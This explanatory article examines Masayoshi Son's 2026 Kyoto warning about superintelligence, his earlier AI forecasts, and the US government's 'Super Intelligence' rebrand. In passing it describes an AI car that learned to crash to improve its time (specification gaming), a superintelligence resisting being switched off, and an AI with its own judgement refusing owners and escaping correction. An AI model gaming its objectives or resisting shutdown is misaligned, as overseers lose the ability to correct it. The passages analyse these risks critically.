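# Masayoshi Son's warning about superintelligence in the wrong hands

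## What Son said in Kyoto on 4 October 2026

On Sunday 4 October 2026 Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology and investment group SoftBank, warned an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" if it fell into the wrong hands. He said countries would have to build trust in one another to keep it under control. Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Son spoke at a side event of the Science and Technology in Society (STS) forum, a yearly meeting of scientists, officials and business leaders. He shared the stage with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The remark made news because Son has spent years telling audiences that AI will benefit humanity and repay its investors.

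Son, who is 69, founded SoftBank in 1981 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Masayoshi Son*, SoftBank and its portfolio companies work in telecommunications, internet services, AI, robotics and clean energy. Since 2017 the group has also run the SoftBank Vision Fund, which buys stakes in technology companies. An Associated Press report published in Newsday in July 2026 describes Son as an early supporter of AI who has invested tens of billions of dollars in it.

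Most of that money, $64.6 billion, has gone to OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI is one of a handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on text, images and program code until the function gives useful answers. Warnings about powerful AI mostly concern frontier models and their successors, because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first.

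### The forum and the side event

The late Japanese politician Koji Omi founded the STS forum, its chairman, Hiroshi Komiyama, recalled in the forum's *Speeches Opening Plenary Session 2025* (2025). The forum held its 23rd annual meeting from 4 to 6 October 2026. More than 1,500 people from over 80 countries, regions and international organisations had attended the year before, according to the forum's *Chairman's Statement* (2025). The forum's provisional *23rd Annual Meeting Program* (2026) listed the 2026 theme as "Navigating Tectonic Shifts in Science, Technology, and Society".

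Son's subject suited the STS forum. Its organisers say on the page *The 23rd Annual Meeting in Kyoto* that they want to "strengthen the lights and control the shadows of science and technology", and they argue that no country can solve such problems alone. The chairman's 2025 statement had already mentioned recurring conflicts, a strained international order and the need for global cooperation. A speaker who mentions a technology's dangers and asks countries to work together is doing what the hosts hope for. This is some reason to be cautious about taking Son's choice of topic as a sign that he has changed his mind.

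Kratsios had come to launch the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a US-led declaration on scientific research that 17 countries endorsed (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). 卜's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*, placed Son at a side event where representatives of Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also took the stage. A Korean news report, *배경훈 "과학기술 정책, 대전환 필요한 시점"* (정, 2026), describes a ceremony that the White House science office led on the same day, where South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, stood beside Kratsios and delegates from some ten other countries. These were almost certainly the same event, in which case Son appealed for trust between countries in front of ministers, at the launch of a programme to speed up science. Kratsios spoke of automated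 laboratories in which robots would run hundreds of experiments in parallel.

### Quotation and paraphrase in the warning

Little of the press coverage is in Son's own words. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, contains two direct quotations from him, the phrase "super dangerous" and the sentence "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." The sentence's slightly broken grammar suggests that Son was speaking English and that the reporter did not edit his words.

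Constantin paraphrases the rest of the warning, including the statement that countries have to build trust in order to control the threat. The phrase used in the headlines, "in the wrong hands", is also paraphrase. Constantin writes that superintelligence in the wrong hands can become "super dangerous", and puts only the last two words in quotation marks. Son may well have said "in the wrong hands", but the English text doesn't establish that he did. 卜 quotes the whole clause in Chinese, but this is weak evidence for Son's exact words because it is a translation, and an earlier paragraph of the same article quotes only the part about danger.

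The Chinese accounts add two points, also in paraphrase. Son said that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, so countries must urgently learn to trust one another if they are to manage AI together. He also said that countries must cooperate against a far greater threat that powerful AI models pose. The second point appears in 卜's article, in the technology site IT之家's *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告* (2026) and in the Indian magazine Organiser's *Soft Bank's Masayoshi Son flags AI risks; Urges global cooperation* (2026). Three outlets are unlikely to have invented the same comparison independently, so it was probably in the report they all drew on.

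The comparison also makes it unclear whether the danger lies in the people who hold the technology or in the technology itself. "The wrong hands" refers to the people. "A threat that powerful AI models pose" could refer to the models, and so could the sentence about humans fighting humans, which makes most sense if humanity faces something other than itself. AI researchers treat the behaviour of the systems as a problem in its own right, since a badly aligned system can do harm that no owner wanted. Their work on this problem, called alignment, tries to make an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that its developers intend. A malicious owner could still use a well-aligned system to do great harm. Son does not use the word "alignment" or distinguish between these two dangers in any of the accounts.

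### The forecasts in the same speech

The rest of the speech was much more familiar. Son said that the capabilities of AI services would keep growing exponentially. He had just given this growth as the reason countries need trust, and it was also the basis of his optimism.

IT之家 and 卜 report that he described the growth in phases. The technology behind chatbots came first. The same technology now drives services that browse the web and write code, and these use more and more general-purpose chips. From 2027, in a third phase, AI programs would be ready to help robots and other devices act in the physical world. (A sub-heading in 卜's article gives the year as 2026, but the text beneath it has "next year".)

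The systems of the present phase are AI agents. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer. To fix a fault in a program, it can open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the errors and try again. *CEO Message*, Son's letter to shareholders (Son, 2026), describes agents that "think and act autonomously, working day and night" towards the goals people give them. This way of working probably explains the remark about chips. The AI model runs mostly on specialised processors, but the browsers and test programs an agent uses run on ordinary ones, so more agents mean more demand for both.

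A third phase would extend the pattern to machines with motors and sensors. The accounts do not record what Son would count as its arrival. Companies were already running robots with AI software well before 2027, and "ready to help" is loose enough that either a demonstration or a factory full of robots might satisfy it. The forecast gives a direction and a date, but little that anyone could later check.

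Son also forecast that by 2040, AI and machines that can learn will account for at least 20% of world GDP, or $46 trillion, and said this was only the beginning. These figures imply a world economy of $230 trillion. World output in 2026 is roughly $120 trillion, so it would have to grow by a little under 5% a year for fourteen years. It is unclear from the reports whether Son meant 2040 dollars, which would include inflation, or today's dollars. If he meant 2040 dollars, that growth is about the average pace since 2000, and AI would account for a fifth of an economy of fairly ordinary size. If he meant today's dollars, he was predicting growth well above the 3% or so a year of recent decades.

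Son had made nearly the same prediction in Tokyo on 14 July, at SoftBank World, an event for the company's corporate customers. Newsday quotes him as saying that "approximately 20% of the world's GDP will be replaced by AI-related industries" in 2040. He estimated that this would take almost $5 trillion a year of investment in data centres, chips, energy systems and other infrastructure. In October he said "at least" instead of "approximately", but the forecast was otherwise the same, and the Chinese accounts present it as something he was repeating. Much of the speech in which he gave the warning was therefore his usual case for AI.

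### One report and its retellings

Nearly all the coverage goes back to one Bloomberg article published on the day of the speech. Constantin and IT之家 both credit it. 卜's Wallstreetcn article names no source but has the same facts as IT之家's, down to Son's age, the nearly $65 billion in OpenAI and the closing line about the beginning. 报刊文摘, a Chinese press digest, labels its *孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”* (2026) a reprint from Wallstreetcn. Organiser's summary has the same points in much the same order. These five articles therefore count as one source, and their agreement is not further evidence that Son said what Bloomberg reported.

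No transcript or recording of Son's speech has turned up, though one may exist. IANS, working from a White House statement, and 정, writing about the Korean minister, both cover the launch of the declaration without mentioning Son. The White House science office's news page lists a press release for 4 October and the remarks Kratsios made at a summit on 9 October, but no remarks from Kyoto. Searches of Japanese-language news also found no report of Son's speech. This is a little surprising, because ケータイ Watch published *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」* (2026) on the same day that Son gave his GDP forecast in July.

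There is still little reason to doubt the two quotations, because Bloomberg printed them within hours of an event that many officials watched. But without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell how long Son spent on the danger, whether he was answering a question or reading a prepared text, or what he said just before and after.

Retellings have filled some of those gaps, and their largest addition concerns Son's motive. According to Constantin, Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic and mentioned, as context, security breaches by AI models in recent months. 卜, citing unnamed observers, says the breaches directly triggered the warning, while IT之家 says the remark reflects the worries they had stirred up. Both may be right, since Son almost certainly knew about the breaches. But no quotation has him mentioning one, and the forum's founding purposes include cooperation, which would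 explain the remark about as well.

Other changes affect the meaning of the warning. IT之家 turns "the wrong hands" into the hands of lawbreakers, which leaves out governments and companies acting within the law. Organiser says Son asked for trust so that countries can develop and deploy advanced AI together. This is far more ambitious than controlling a threat together, and no other account includes it. 卜 replaces humans fighting humans with countries opposing countries, and turns Son's "luxury" into a flat statement that humanity has no room left for such rivalry. When 报刊文摘 reprinted the article on 8 October, its editors moved that sentence into the headline, with "no room" in quotation marks, and added below it the story of David Robinson, an OpenAI safety specialist who had just resigned in protest.

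## What Son had said about superintelligence and its dangers before

IT之家 called Son's Kyoto remark a rare warning about AI safety. Most of his earlier speeches support that description, but in June 2023 he told SoftBank's shareholders that superintelligence could have more frightening results than the atomic bomb if the wrong people used it, and that AI needed regulation. He has made public forecasts about machine intelligence since at least 2010, and his comments on its dangers in that time have ranged from a joke about protein to the 2023 warning.

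### The early forecasts

Son dates his fascination with computers to January 1975, when he was 17 and living in San Francisco. In *It all began with a photo*, his 2025 letter to SoftBank shareholders, he recalls seeing a magazine photograph of a microcomputer chip and being unable to stop crying. *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010) compared the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip with the number of cells in a human brain, which he put at about 30 billion. He predicted that chips would have more transistors than the brain has cells in 2018, and 100,000 times as many by 2040. He also said SoftBank would help create a "brain computer", a machine that acquires both its data and its algorithms by itself. Chips did reach roughly 30 billion transistors around 2018, but they did not become as intelligent as people.

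Son called "symbiosis between humankind and computer" the biggest theme of the plan and illustrated it with a case that had gone wrong. In the slide's garbled English, a car with AI "learned to crush into the driving course to drive faster". Presumably it had learned to crash because that improved its time. AI researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a system does what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted. It is a small example of an alignment failure that can happen without a malicious owner.

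The next slides are about emotion. Son seems to have matched emotion with a mind's goals, as he matched knowledge with data and wisdom with algorithms. He apparently thought a learning machine would need something like feelings to want the right things, an idea he returned to in 2023.

In February 2017, Son spoke at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's yearly conference in Barcelona. He said that computers would overtake human intelligence within thirty years, and that even a pair of sneakers would have more computing power than a person. "We will be less than our shoes," he said. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports that, when asked whether this could be dangerous for humankind, Son answered, "If we misuse it, it will be a risk," and added that AI could be a partner if people used it well. So he already thought that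 the danger lay in how people used AI, but "we" includes everybody, and he did not mention criminals, hostile states or any rule that might stop them.

### The warning of June 2023

Son spoke at SoftBank's annual shareholder meeting on 21 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to SoftBank's Japanese transcript, he said he had cried for days the previous October because he felt he had achieved so little. He had then decided to become an "architect" of humanity's future and had come up with 630 inventions in eight months, though he admitted that most were probably duds. He predicted that AI would design robots that would build more robots, and he compared the result to an all-knowing, all-powerful god. He said it would prevent accidents, protect people from disease and disaster, and supply their needs at almost no cost, but his prepared speech contained no warning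 about its dangers.

Son gave the warning in answer to a shareholder who asked what he thought of Elon Musk and others who wanted AI development to stop. Son said he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI needed regulation. He compared it to cars, which provide safe transport because of speed limits, red lights and laws against drunk driving. He said that if the wrong people used superintelligence in the wrong way, the results could in a sense be more frightening than the atomic bomb, so he wanted rules against such uses. He did not want AI development to stop, because societies that adopted cars early had grown richer and he expected the same of AI.

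His Japanese phrase, 間違った人に ("by the wrong people"), is very close to "in the wrong hands", which makes it more likely that he used the English phrase in Kyoto.

Son's comparisons with cars and with the atomic bomb are hard to reconcile. Traffic law improved as legislators learned from crashes, which works as long as each accident is small. If a single misuse of superintelligence could be worse than an atomic bomb, there may be no chance to improve the law afterward. Each country can also set its own speed limits, while limits on nuclear arsenals have depended on treaties. Son based his remedy on traffic law and did not mention agreements between countries.

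Another shareholder worried about a war between AI and humanity, as in the film *The Terminator*. Son replied that the risk existed and that he too had found the film frightening. He thought people could run AI safely if they began now with regulation and other preventive work. He also said that a few per cent of people are always bad, and that they could use AI for harm if it remains a mere tool. He therefore thought AI should have reason (理性) as well as intelligence, so that it can restrain itself. He believed this was possible, and mentioned that he had been patenting "emotion engines" since he invented Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, ten years earlier.

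This remedy has a drawback that Son did not discuss. A machine that can refuse a bad owner has to act on its own judgement, so it can also refuse a good one. ChatGPT already turned down some requests, as he pointed out, but its developers could change which ones. If a system were far cleverer than its developers and had a will of its own, they might be unable to correct it, so its judgement would have to be right from the start. Son's protection against the wrong people therefore requires someone to have already solved the problem the shareholder raised in asking about *The Terminator*.

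### From warning to reassurance

Less than four months later, on 4 October 2023, exactly three years before Kyoto, Son spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI) at SoftBank World. By AGI he meant AI that surpasses people in almost all areas. Reuters (2023) quotes him as saying that AI "is now self learning, self training, and self inferencing, just like human beings". Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reports that he compared people who resisted the technology to goldfish. TechSpot's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* reports him saying that Japanese companies needed to "wake up". In these reports the risk he describes is that people will refuse AI and fall behind, and his remedy is to adopt it faster.

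In June 2024 Son told shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that everything SoftBank had done until then was a warm-up. Fortune (2024) wrote of his "penchant for drama". The transcript, SoftBank's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), also contains his reasons. His father had died of cancer the year before and his mother had had a stroke. He argued that AI only as clever as people would merely replace them, whereas a far greater intelligence might cure such diseases, stop pandemics or save the earth from a meteorite. He said he had decided on this mission on 11 June 2023, ten days before he compared AI with the atomic bomb, and had kept it to himself for a year. The mission alone therefore can't explain why such warnings became harder to find.

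At the 2024 meeting, a shareholder asked whether ASI could end war, and Son said he thought it could. He said many people feared that AGI or ASI would destroy humanity, but he expected the opposite. He was more afraid of letting a few particular people have nuclear bombs. He thought ASI would be much wiser than those people and would find ways to protect everyone from harm. So he still worried about the wrong people, but he now saw AI as protection against them rather than a weapon they might use. When someone else asked what he worried about, he mentioned accidents and said he had almost no worries about the business.

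His confidence rested on an argument about emotions. Dogs and cats have them, he said, and they come from nerve cells making and breaking connections. He reasoned that a system with far more connections must also be capable of emotion, and that emotion at its highest becomes compassion. The last step is the weak one. The people Son did not trust with nuclear bombs also have emotions, and he gave no reason to think that great intelligence makes a mind kind. SoftBank was more careful. In a video shown at the same meeting, the company named "responsible AI" as its most important sustainability issue and promised a system of AI governance for the whole group.

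Son remained optimistic through 2025. On 3 February he appeared in Tokyo with Altman to launch an AI service for large companies. He compared firms with and without such systems to countries with and without electricity (SoftBank, 2025). In July the two men argued that progress in robotics would help start a "self-improvement" loop (The Japan Times, 2025), which they presented as good news. Many safety researchers, however, regard AI that improves itself as one of the most dangerous possibilities, because each generation could leave people less time to check the next.

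Son gave his most elaborate reassurance in Seoul on 5 December 2025, when he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung. He said the subject was now "ASI, ASI, ASI", according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5*. He used the goldfish comparison again, but this time he applied it to everybody. He said that the human brain is 10,000 times better than a goldfish's and that ASI would be as far above people, so "we will become fish". He said ASI would treat people as people treat their pets, trying to make them happy and live with them in peace, and would have no need to eat them because it does not eat protein. Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now", according to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. Commentators have also attributed the protein argument to the February event with Altman, but SoftBank's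 account of that day does not include it, and the Seoul report is the firmer source.

A superintelligence could harm people if it had a use for the same land, energy or metals, or if they tried to switch it off. Hardly anyone who worries about superintelligence expects it to eat people. Humans have wiped out many species they never ate by clearing the land those species lived on. Son's own example from 2010, a car that learned to crash, also had nothing to do with hunger. The comparison with pets is not very comforting either, since most animals are not pets and an owner decides where a pet lives and whether it breeds.

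Son also said in Seoul that it was time to stop thinking that humans could control, teach or manage AI, and to consider how to live with it in harmony. The remark appears in The Star's *SoftBank's Arm plans to set up chip design facility in South Korea* (2025), a Reuters story. He had made part of this point in June 2023, when he said that AI at 10,000 times human ability would be beyond anything people could program or teach, but that year he also wanted regulation.

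The remark is hard to reconcile with what Son said in Kyoto, because if people cannot control superintelligence, neither can countries that trust one another. The two statements are compatible if he meant in Kyoto that governments should control who builds and owns such systems, even though people cannot control the systems themselves. But he does not make this distinction in any account of either speech.

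### The summer of 2026

At the shareholder meeting on 24 June 2026, Son, then 68, said he would not hand over the business in his sixties as he had once planned. He said he would instead pursue ASI in his seventies, and that he had to be number one. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes him, in translation, as saying, "We will control the 4 corners of ASI." The corners come from the board game Othello and stand for AI models, chips, data centres and robots. He was talking about SoftBank's place in the market, not about controlling AI in the sense of his Seoul remark.

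Son dismissed investors' fears of a bubble. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son* quotes him as calling such talk "blasphemy against AI", while Constellation Research has "an insult". Both are translations from Japanese, and in both Son speaks of AI as something that people can offend. AP's *SoftBank Group's CEO says $5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026) reports that at SoftBank World three weeks later, he called the bubble a "foolish question" and said that people who condemn AI are "spitting upward", a Japanese idiom meaning that the spit will fall back in their faces. The report includes no remarks from him about danger, though he gave the speech less than three months before Kyoto.

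Son is more careful in his letter to shareholders, dated the same day as the June meeting. He writes that high intelligence is not enough, and that ASI must be "guided by wisdom" and work in harmony with human reason and morality. He describes SoftBank's mission as spreading such intelligence as a foundation for society, and wants the company to become the leading "platform provider" for it, supplying everything from the chips to the robots. He adds that people will become richer, freer and happier "if ASI is used in the right way", the same condition he had set in Barcelona nine years earlier. This implies that there is a wrong way to use it, but he does not describe one. He also does not explain how engineers would build wisdom into a system or who would check that they had succeeded.

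The letter also calls ASI "a tool, a colleague, and a partner". In 2023 Son had argued that AI must not remain a mere tool, and in Seoul, less than seven months before the letter, he said people would be its pets. The pet image conflicts with calling ASI a tool, since pets do not use their owners as tools. He may choose his images to suit the audience, in which case none of them should be read as a settled theory of superintelligence.

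### Changing numbers and dates

The forecasts have shifted as well.

| Occasion | Forecast | Danger | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 30-Year Vision, June 2010 | Chips have more transistors than the brain has cells by 2018 | Machine learns the wrong lesson (the AI car) | "Symbiosis"; machines with emotion | Son |
| Barcelona, February 2017 | Computers overtake people within 30 years | Misuse | Using AI well | Pressman |
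| Shareholder meeting, June 2023 | AI overtakes people within 10 years; 10,000 times all human wisdom combined within decades | The wrong people; war with machines | Regulation; AI with reason | SoftBank |
| SoftBank World, October 2023 | AGI, ten times all human intelligence combined, within 10 years; ASI within 20 | Falling behind | Adopting AI | Reuters, TechSpot |
| Shareholder meeting, June 2024 | AGI in 3 to 5 years; ASI, 10,000 times the cleverest person, in about 10 | A few people with nuclear bombs | ASI itself | SoftBank |
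| Seoul, December 2025 | ASI 10,000 times smarter than people | None; ASI has no need to eat people | Living in harmony | RTÉ, The Star |
| Letter to shareholders, June 2026 | ASI in Son's seventies (2027 to 2037) | Wrong use, by implication | Wisdom and morality | Son |

Son has kept using the figure of 10,000, but he has applied it to different things. Fortune (2017) reports that in Barcelona he predicted machines with an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for the average person. On his reckoning this makes them 100 times as intelligent, so Pressman's "1,000 times" is probably a slip. In June 2023 Son spoke of 10,000 times the combined wisdom of all humanity. A year later he spoke of 10,000 times a single genius, which is a vastly smaller claim when there are eight billion people. Son was open about having chosen the number himself. He told shareholders in 2024 that a hundred times would do just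 as well, because people would be no match for either.

Son's forecasts also moved closer quickly. In October 2023 he expected ASI within twenty years, or by 2043, and eight months later he expected it in about ten, or around 2034. His forecast for AGI went from ten years to between three and five. He explained that he had been deliberately cautious in public when he said ten. But he had also changed his definition of AGI, from ten times as intelligent as all of humanity in 2023 to within the human range in 2024, from an ordinary person to a genius at ten times that level. Such a lower standard could bring the date forward even if he didn't expect faster progress, so his shorter timeline is poor evidence that he had seen AI speeding up, though he may have.

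### What was new in Kyoto

"Super dangerous" is, if anything, milder than "more frightening than the atomic bomb". Son had been saying since 2017 that the danger lay in misuse, and in 2023 he had spoken of the wrong people and of regulation. The Kyoto remark looks like a break mainly because he had told audiences in between that superintelligence would protect them, or that it would not eat them.

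Such warnings from Son can still fairly be called "rare". He also tended to discuss the danger after others brought it up, as an audience member did in Barcelona and shareholders did in 2023. It is unclear from the press reports whether he raised the subject himself in Kyoto, which would have been a change.

Son's appeal to countries to trust one another seems to be new. He didn't make it in any of the earlier statements, although his 2023 comparison with the atomic bomb gave him a reason to. The rules he had in mind then were like traffic laws, which a country can pass alone.

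In 2024 Son expected ASI to end war, but in Kyoto he put peace first, saying that people had to stop fighting one another because they had AI to deal with.

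## What "superintelligence" means in the warning

People in the Kyoto audience could have understood "superintelligence" in at least three ways. Philosophers and computer scientists use the word for a machine that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Son uses it for a machine many times smarter than a person, usually 10,000 times. The American officials beside him had been using "Super Intelligence" for the past twelve days to mean all AI, including programs already on the market.

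### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

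The usual modern definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every living mathematician but cannot run a business or win an argument doesn't qualify. The definition does not specify the system's goals, whether it is conscious or who owns it.

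Bostrom described three forms that such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees, so it can think things that a human never could, even with unlimited time. Bostrom expected that any of them could eventually build the others.

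The form of superintelligence matters for defense. An attacker with a speed superintelligence might do in an afternoon what now takes a team years, but human experts could still follow each step if they had the time. If the attacker had a quality superintelligence, the experts might not understand the attack even afterwards.

### Multiplying intelligence by 10,000

Son's figure of 10,000 times has no unit. Saying that one thing is 10,000 times greater than another requires a scale with a true zero, such as metres or kilograms, and psychologists have no such scale for intelligence. The same problem applies to a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

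In Barcelona, Son predicted machines with an IQ of 10,000, but an IQ score is a rank within a human population. Test makers set the average at 100 and spread the other scores around it so that about 98% of people score below 130 and about 99.9% below 145. Someone with a score of 150 is not one and a half times as clever as someone with 100, just as 15 degrees Celsius is not one and a half times as warm as 10. If the formula were extended to all eight billion people alive, the top person would score about 195, and no human population is large enough for anyone in it to rank at 10,000.

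Son may have been thinking of the number of brain cells when he said that the human brain is 10,000 times better than a goldfish's. A person has about 86 billion nerve cells and an adult zebrafish, a smaller relative of the goldfish, has around ten million, a ratio of 8,600 to 1. But the number of nerve cells is a poor measure of intelligence, since an African elephant has roughly three times as many as a person.

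Speed, number of copies and length of task can all be multiplied, but the same factor gives very different results. Take a software project that would keep one skilled programmer busy for 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A machine with the same skill and 10,000 times the speed would finish it in an hour. (Bostrom used the same factor. He estimated that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.)

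Now suppose there are 10,000 copies of the machine, each working at human speed. They would also need an hour if the work divided perfectly between them, but most work doesn't. If a tenth of the project has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the last, that tenth takes 1,000 hours however many copies there are. The rest takes 54 minutes. The whole project then takes six weeks of work around the clock, so 10,000 copies finish only ten times faster than one. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it comes up again in the dispute over how fast AI can improve itself. Neither the fast machine nor any of the copies is cleverer than the programmer, so both approaches would fail if the project needed an idea that the programmer would never have.

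The length of tasks is closer to what people mean by ability. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of programming task, in hours of human work, at which a model fails half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By this measure, the best model in early 2026 was already 1,440 times better than GPT-3.5. A model 10,000 times better would reach 83 hours, or about two weeks of office work, and three more doublings would take a model past that. A program that can do two weeks of coding is useful, but it is hardly what Son has in mind. He compares AI with people, not with GPT-3.5, and people have no standard task length to multiply, since some spend a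 whole career on one problem.

Even this scale is becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Son's 10,000 is therefore best read as a figure of speech for a mind that people could not compete with, which fits his remark that a hundred times would do just as well. That is close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but one could test for Bostrom's kind by checking whether people still outperform the machine in any domain, whereas nobody could check whether a machine had reached Son's number.

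### How the US government renamed AI

The American usage began with President Donald Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces it to July 2025, when Trump launched the administration's AI plan and said, "I don't like the name artificial anything." In December 2025 he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, whose choices included "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme". Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would from then on use "Super Intelligence", or SI, which had not been an option in the poll.

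Officials quickly adopted the new term. The State Department told diplomats to change every reference in their documents, and Kratsios used the term at the UN the next day. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made the change binding on the executive branch. Five days later Kratsios launched the Kyoto Vision, a declaration that, as Constantin noted, never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

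The order's stated reason is that today's frontier systems do far more than people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence", and that the new term better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". But Trump had complained about the old name fourteen months earlier and tried several replacements, so officials seem to have found this argument after he had decided. Hendrix connects the choice with Trump's wish to appear dominant, and quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins."

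The order's reasons concern frontier systems, but its definition covers far more. According to Giella, the order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The statute defines this as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. An email filter that predicts which messages are spam and a program that recommends films both seem to meet this definition, though neither is superintelligent in Good's or Bostrom's sense.

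A narrower definition may follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That adviser is Kratsios, who shared the stage with Son. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged in the meantime, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for privacy professionals. Giella was still quoting the old statute on 6 December, a week after the deadline.

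The government has not used the term consistently. Giella found that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but that half of the twelve projects listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence". He was in effect defending Bostrom's definition against the president's. Trump seems to switch between the two definitions. On 4 December he praised the new name, then added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

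### The warning under each meaning

Under Bostrom's definition, Son's warning is a forecast about a machine that nobody has built, so no incident from 2026 can prove it right or wrong. Incidents can show only how today's weaker systems behave and how well people guard them. The definition also makes the warning more alarming, because a system that outperforms its owners at everything could probably outwit them too, and Good had already said his hopes depended on the machine being docile. Under Son's multiple, the warning is much the same forecast, but people might disagree about whether the danger had arrived.

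In the American sense, Son was talking about the present. The Kyoto Vision treats SI as something that already exists. IANS reported that the signatories recognised that SI is already speeding up research tasks and promised to give more scientists access to it. If Son was using his hosts' word, he was saying that existing AI can become very dangerous in the wrong hands. This claim is more modest and people can check it, but it is awkward to make at the launch of a plan to spread the technology.

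Son was more likely making a forecast. He has talked about ASI for years, and the accounts of his speech connect the warning with the exponential growth of AI's abilities, which matters most if the worst is still to come. But he was a guest at an American event and might well have adopted the American term, and no English account puts "superintelligence" in quotation marks. The comparison with a threat from "powerful AI models" fits either reading.

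If he meant a future machine, his call for urgency depends on how soon it will come. Son's answer to this is much the same as Good's.

### Models that design models

Around June 2026 Son said he had learned from Sam Altman and OpenAI's engineers that "a model is designing" a future model. He concluded that each model would produce its successor until AI was "exponentially smarter than all of us", according to Quartz, which cites CNBC. That was what he meant by superintelligence, and he now expected it within two years.

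AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says this requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said in the analysis that Quartz describes that it had not reached that point. When asked about Son's remark, OpenAI would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had released in February. Engineers had used early versions of that model to diagnose faults in its own training, oversee its deployment and evaluate test results, but people were still in charge of the design.

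Son's step from one model designing the next to a machine "exponentially smarter than all of us" needs four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.
2. When they do it, AI improves faster than it would with people alone.
3. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even as the easy discoveries run out.
4. Nothing that AI cannot speed up, such as a shortage of chips, stops the process before machines are far beyond people.

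People often treat the second and third premises as one, but simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose AI takes twelve months to double in ability, by whatever measure, and each doubling halves the time to the next. The doublings take twelve months, then six, then three, and however many there are, the total never reaches twenty-four months. That is Good's explosion, at least until physical limits end it. Now suppose the remaining problems get harder so fast that each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, in spite of all the help from AI. The doublings take twelve months, then 13.2, then 14.5. Progress is still faster than people could manage alone, but there is no explosion. Evidence that AI helps researchers is compatible with both series.

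#### Can AI do the research?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI was aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028.

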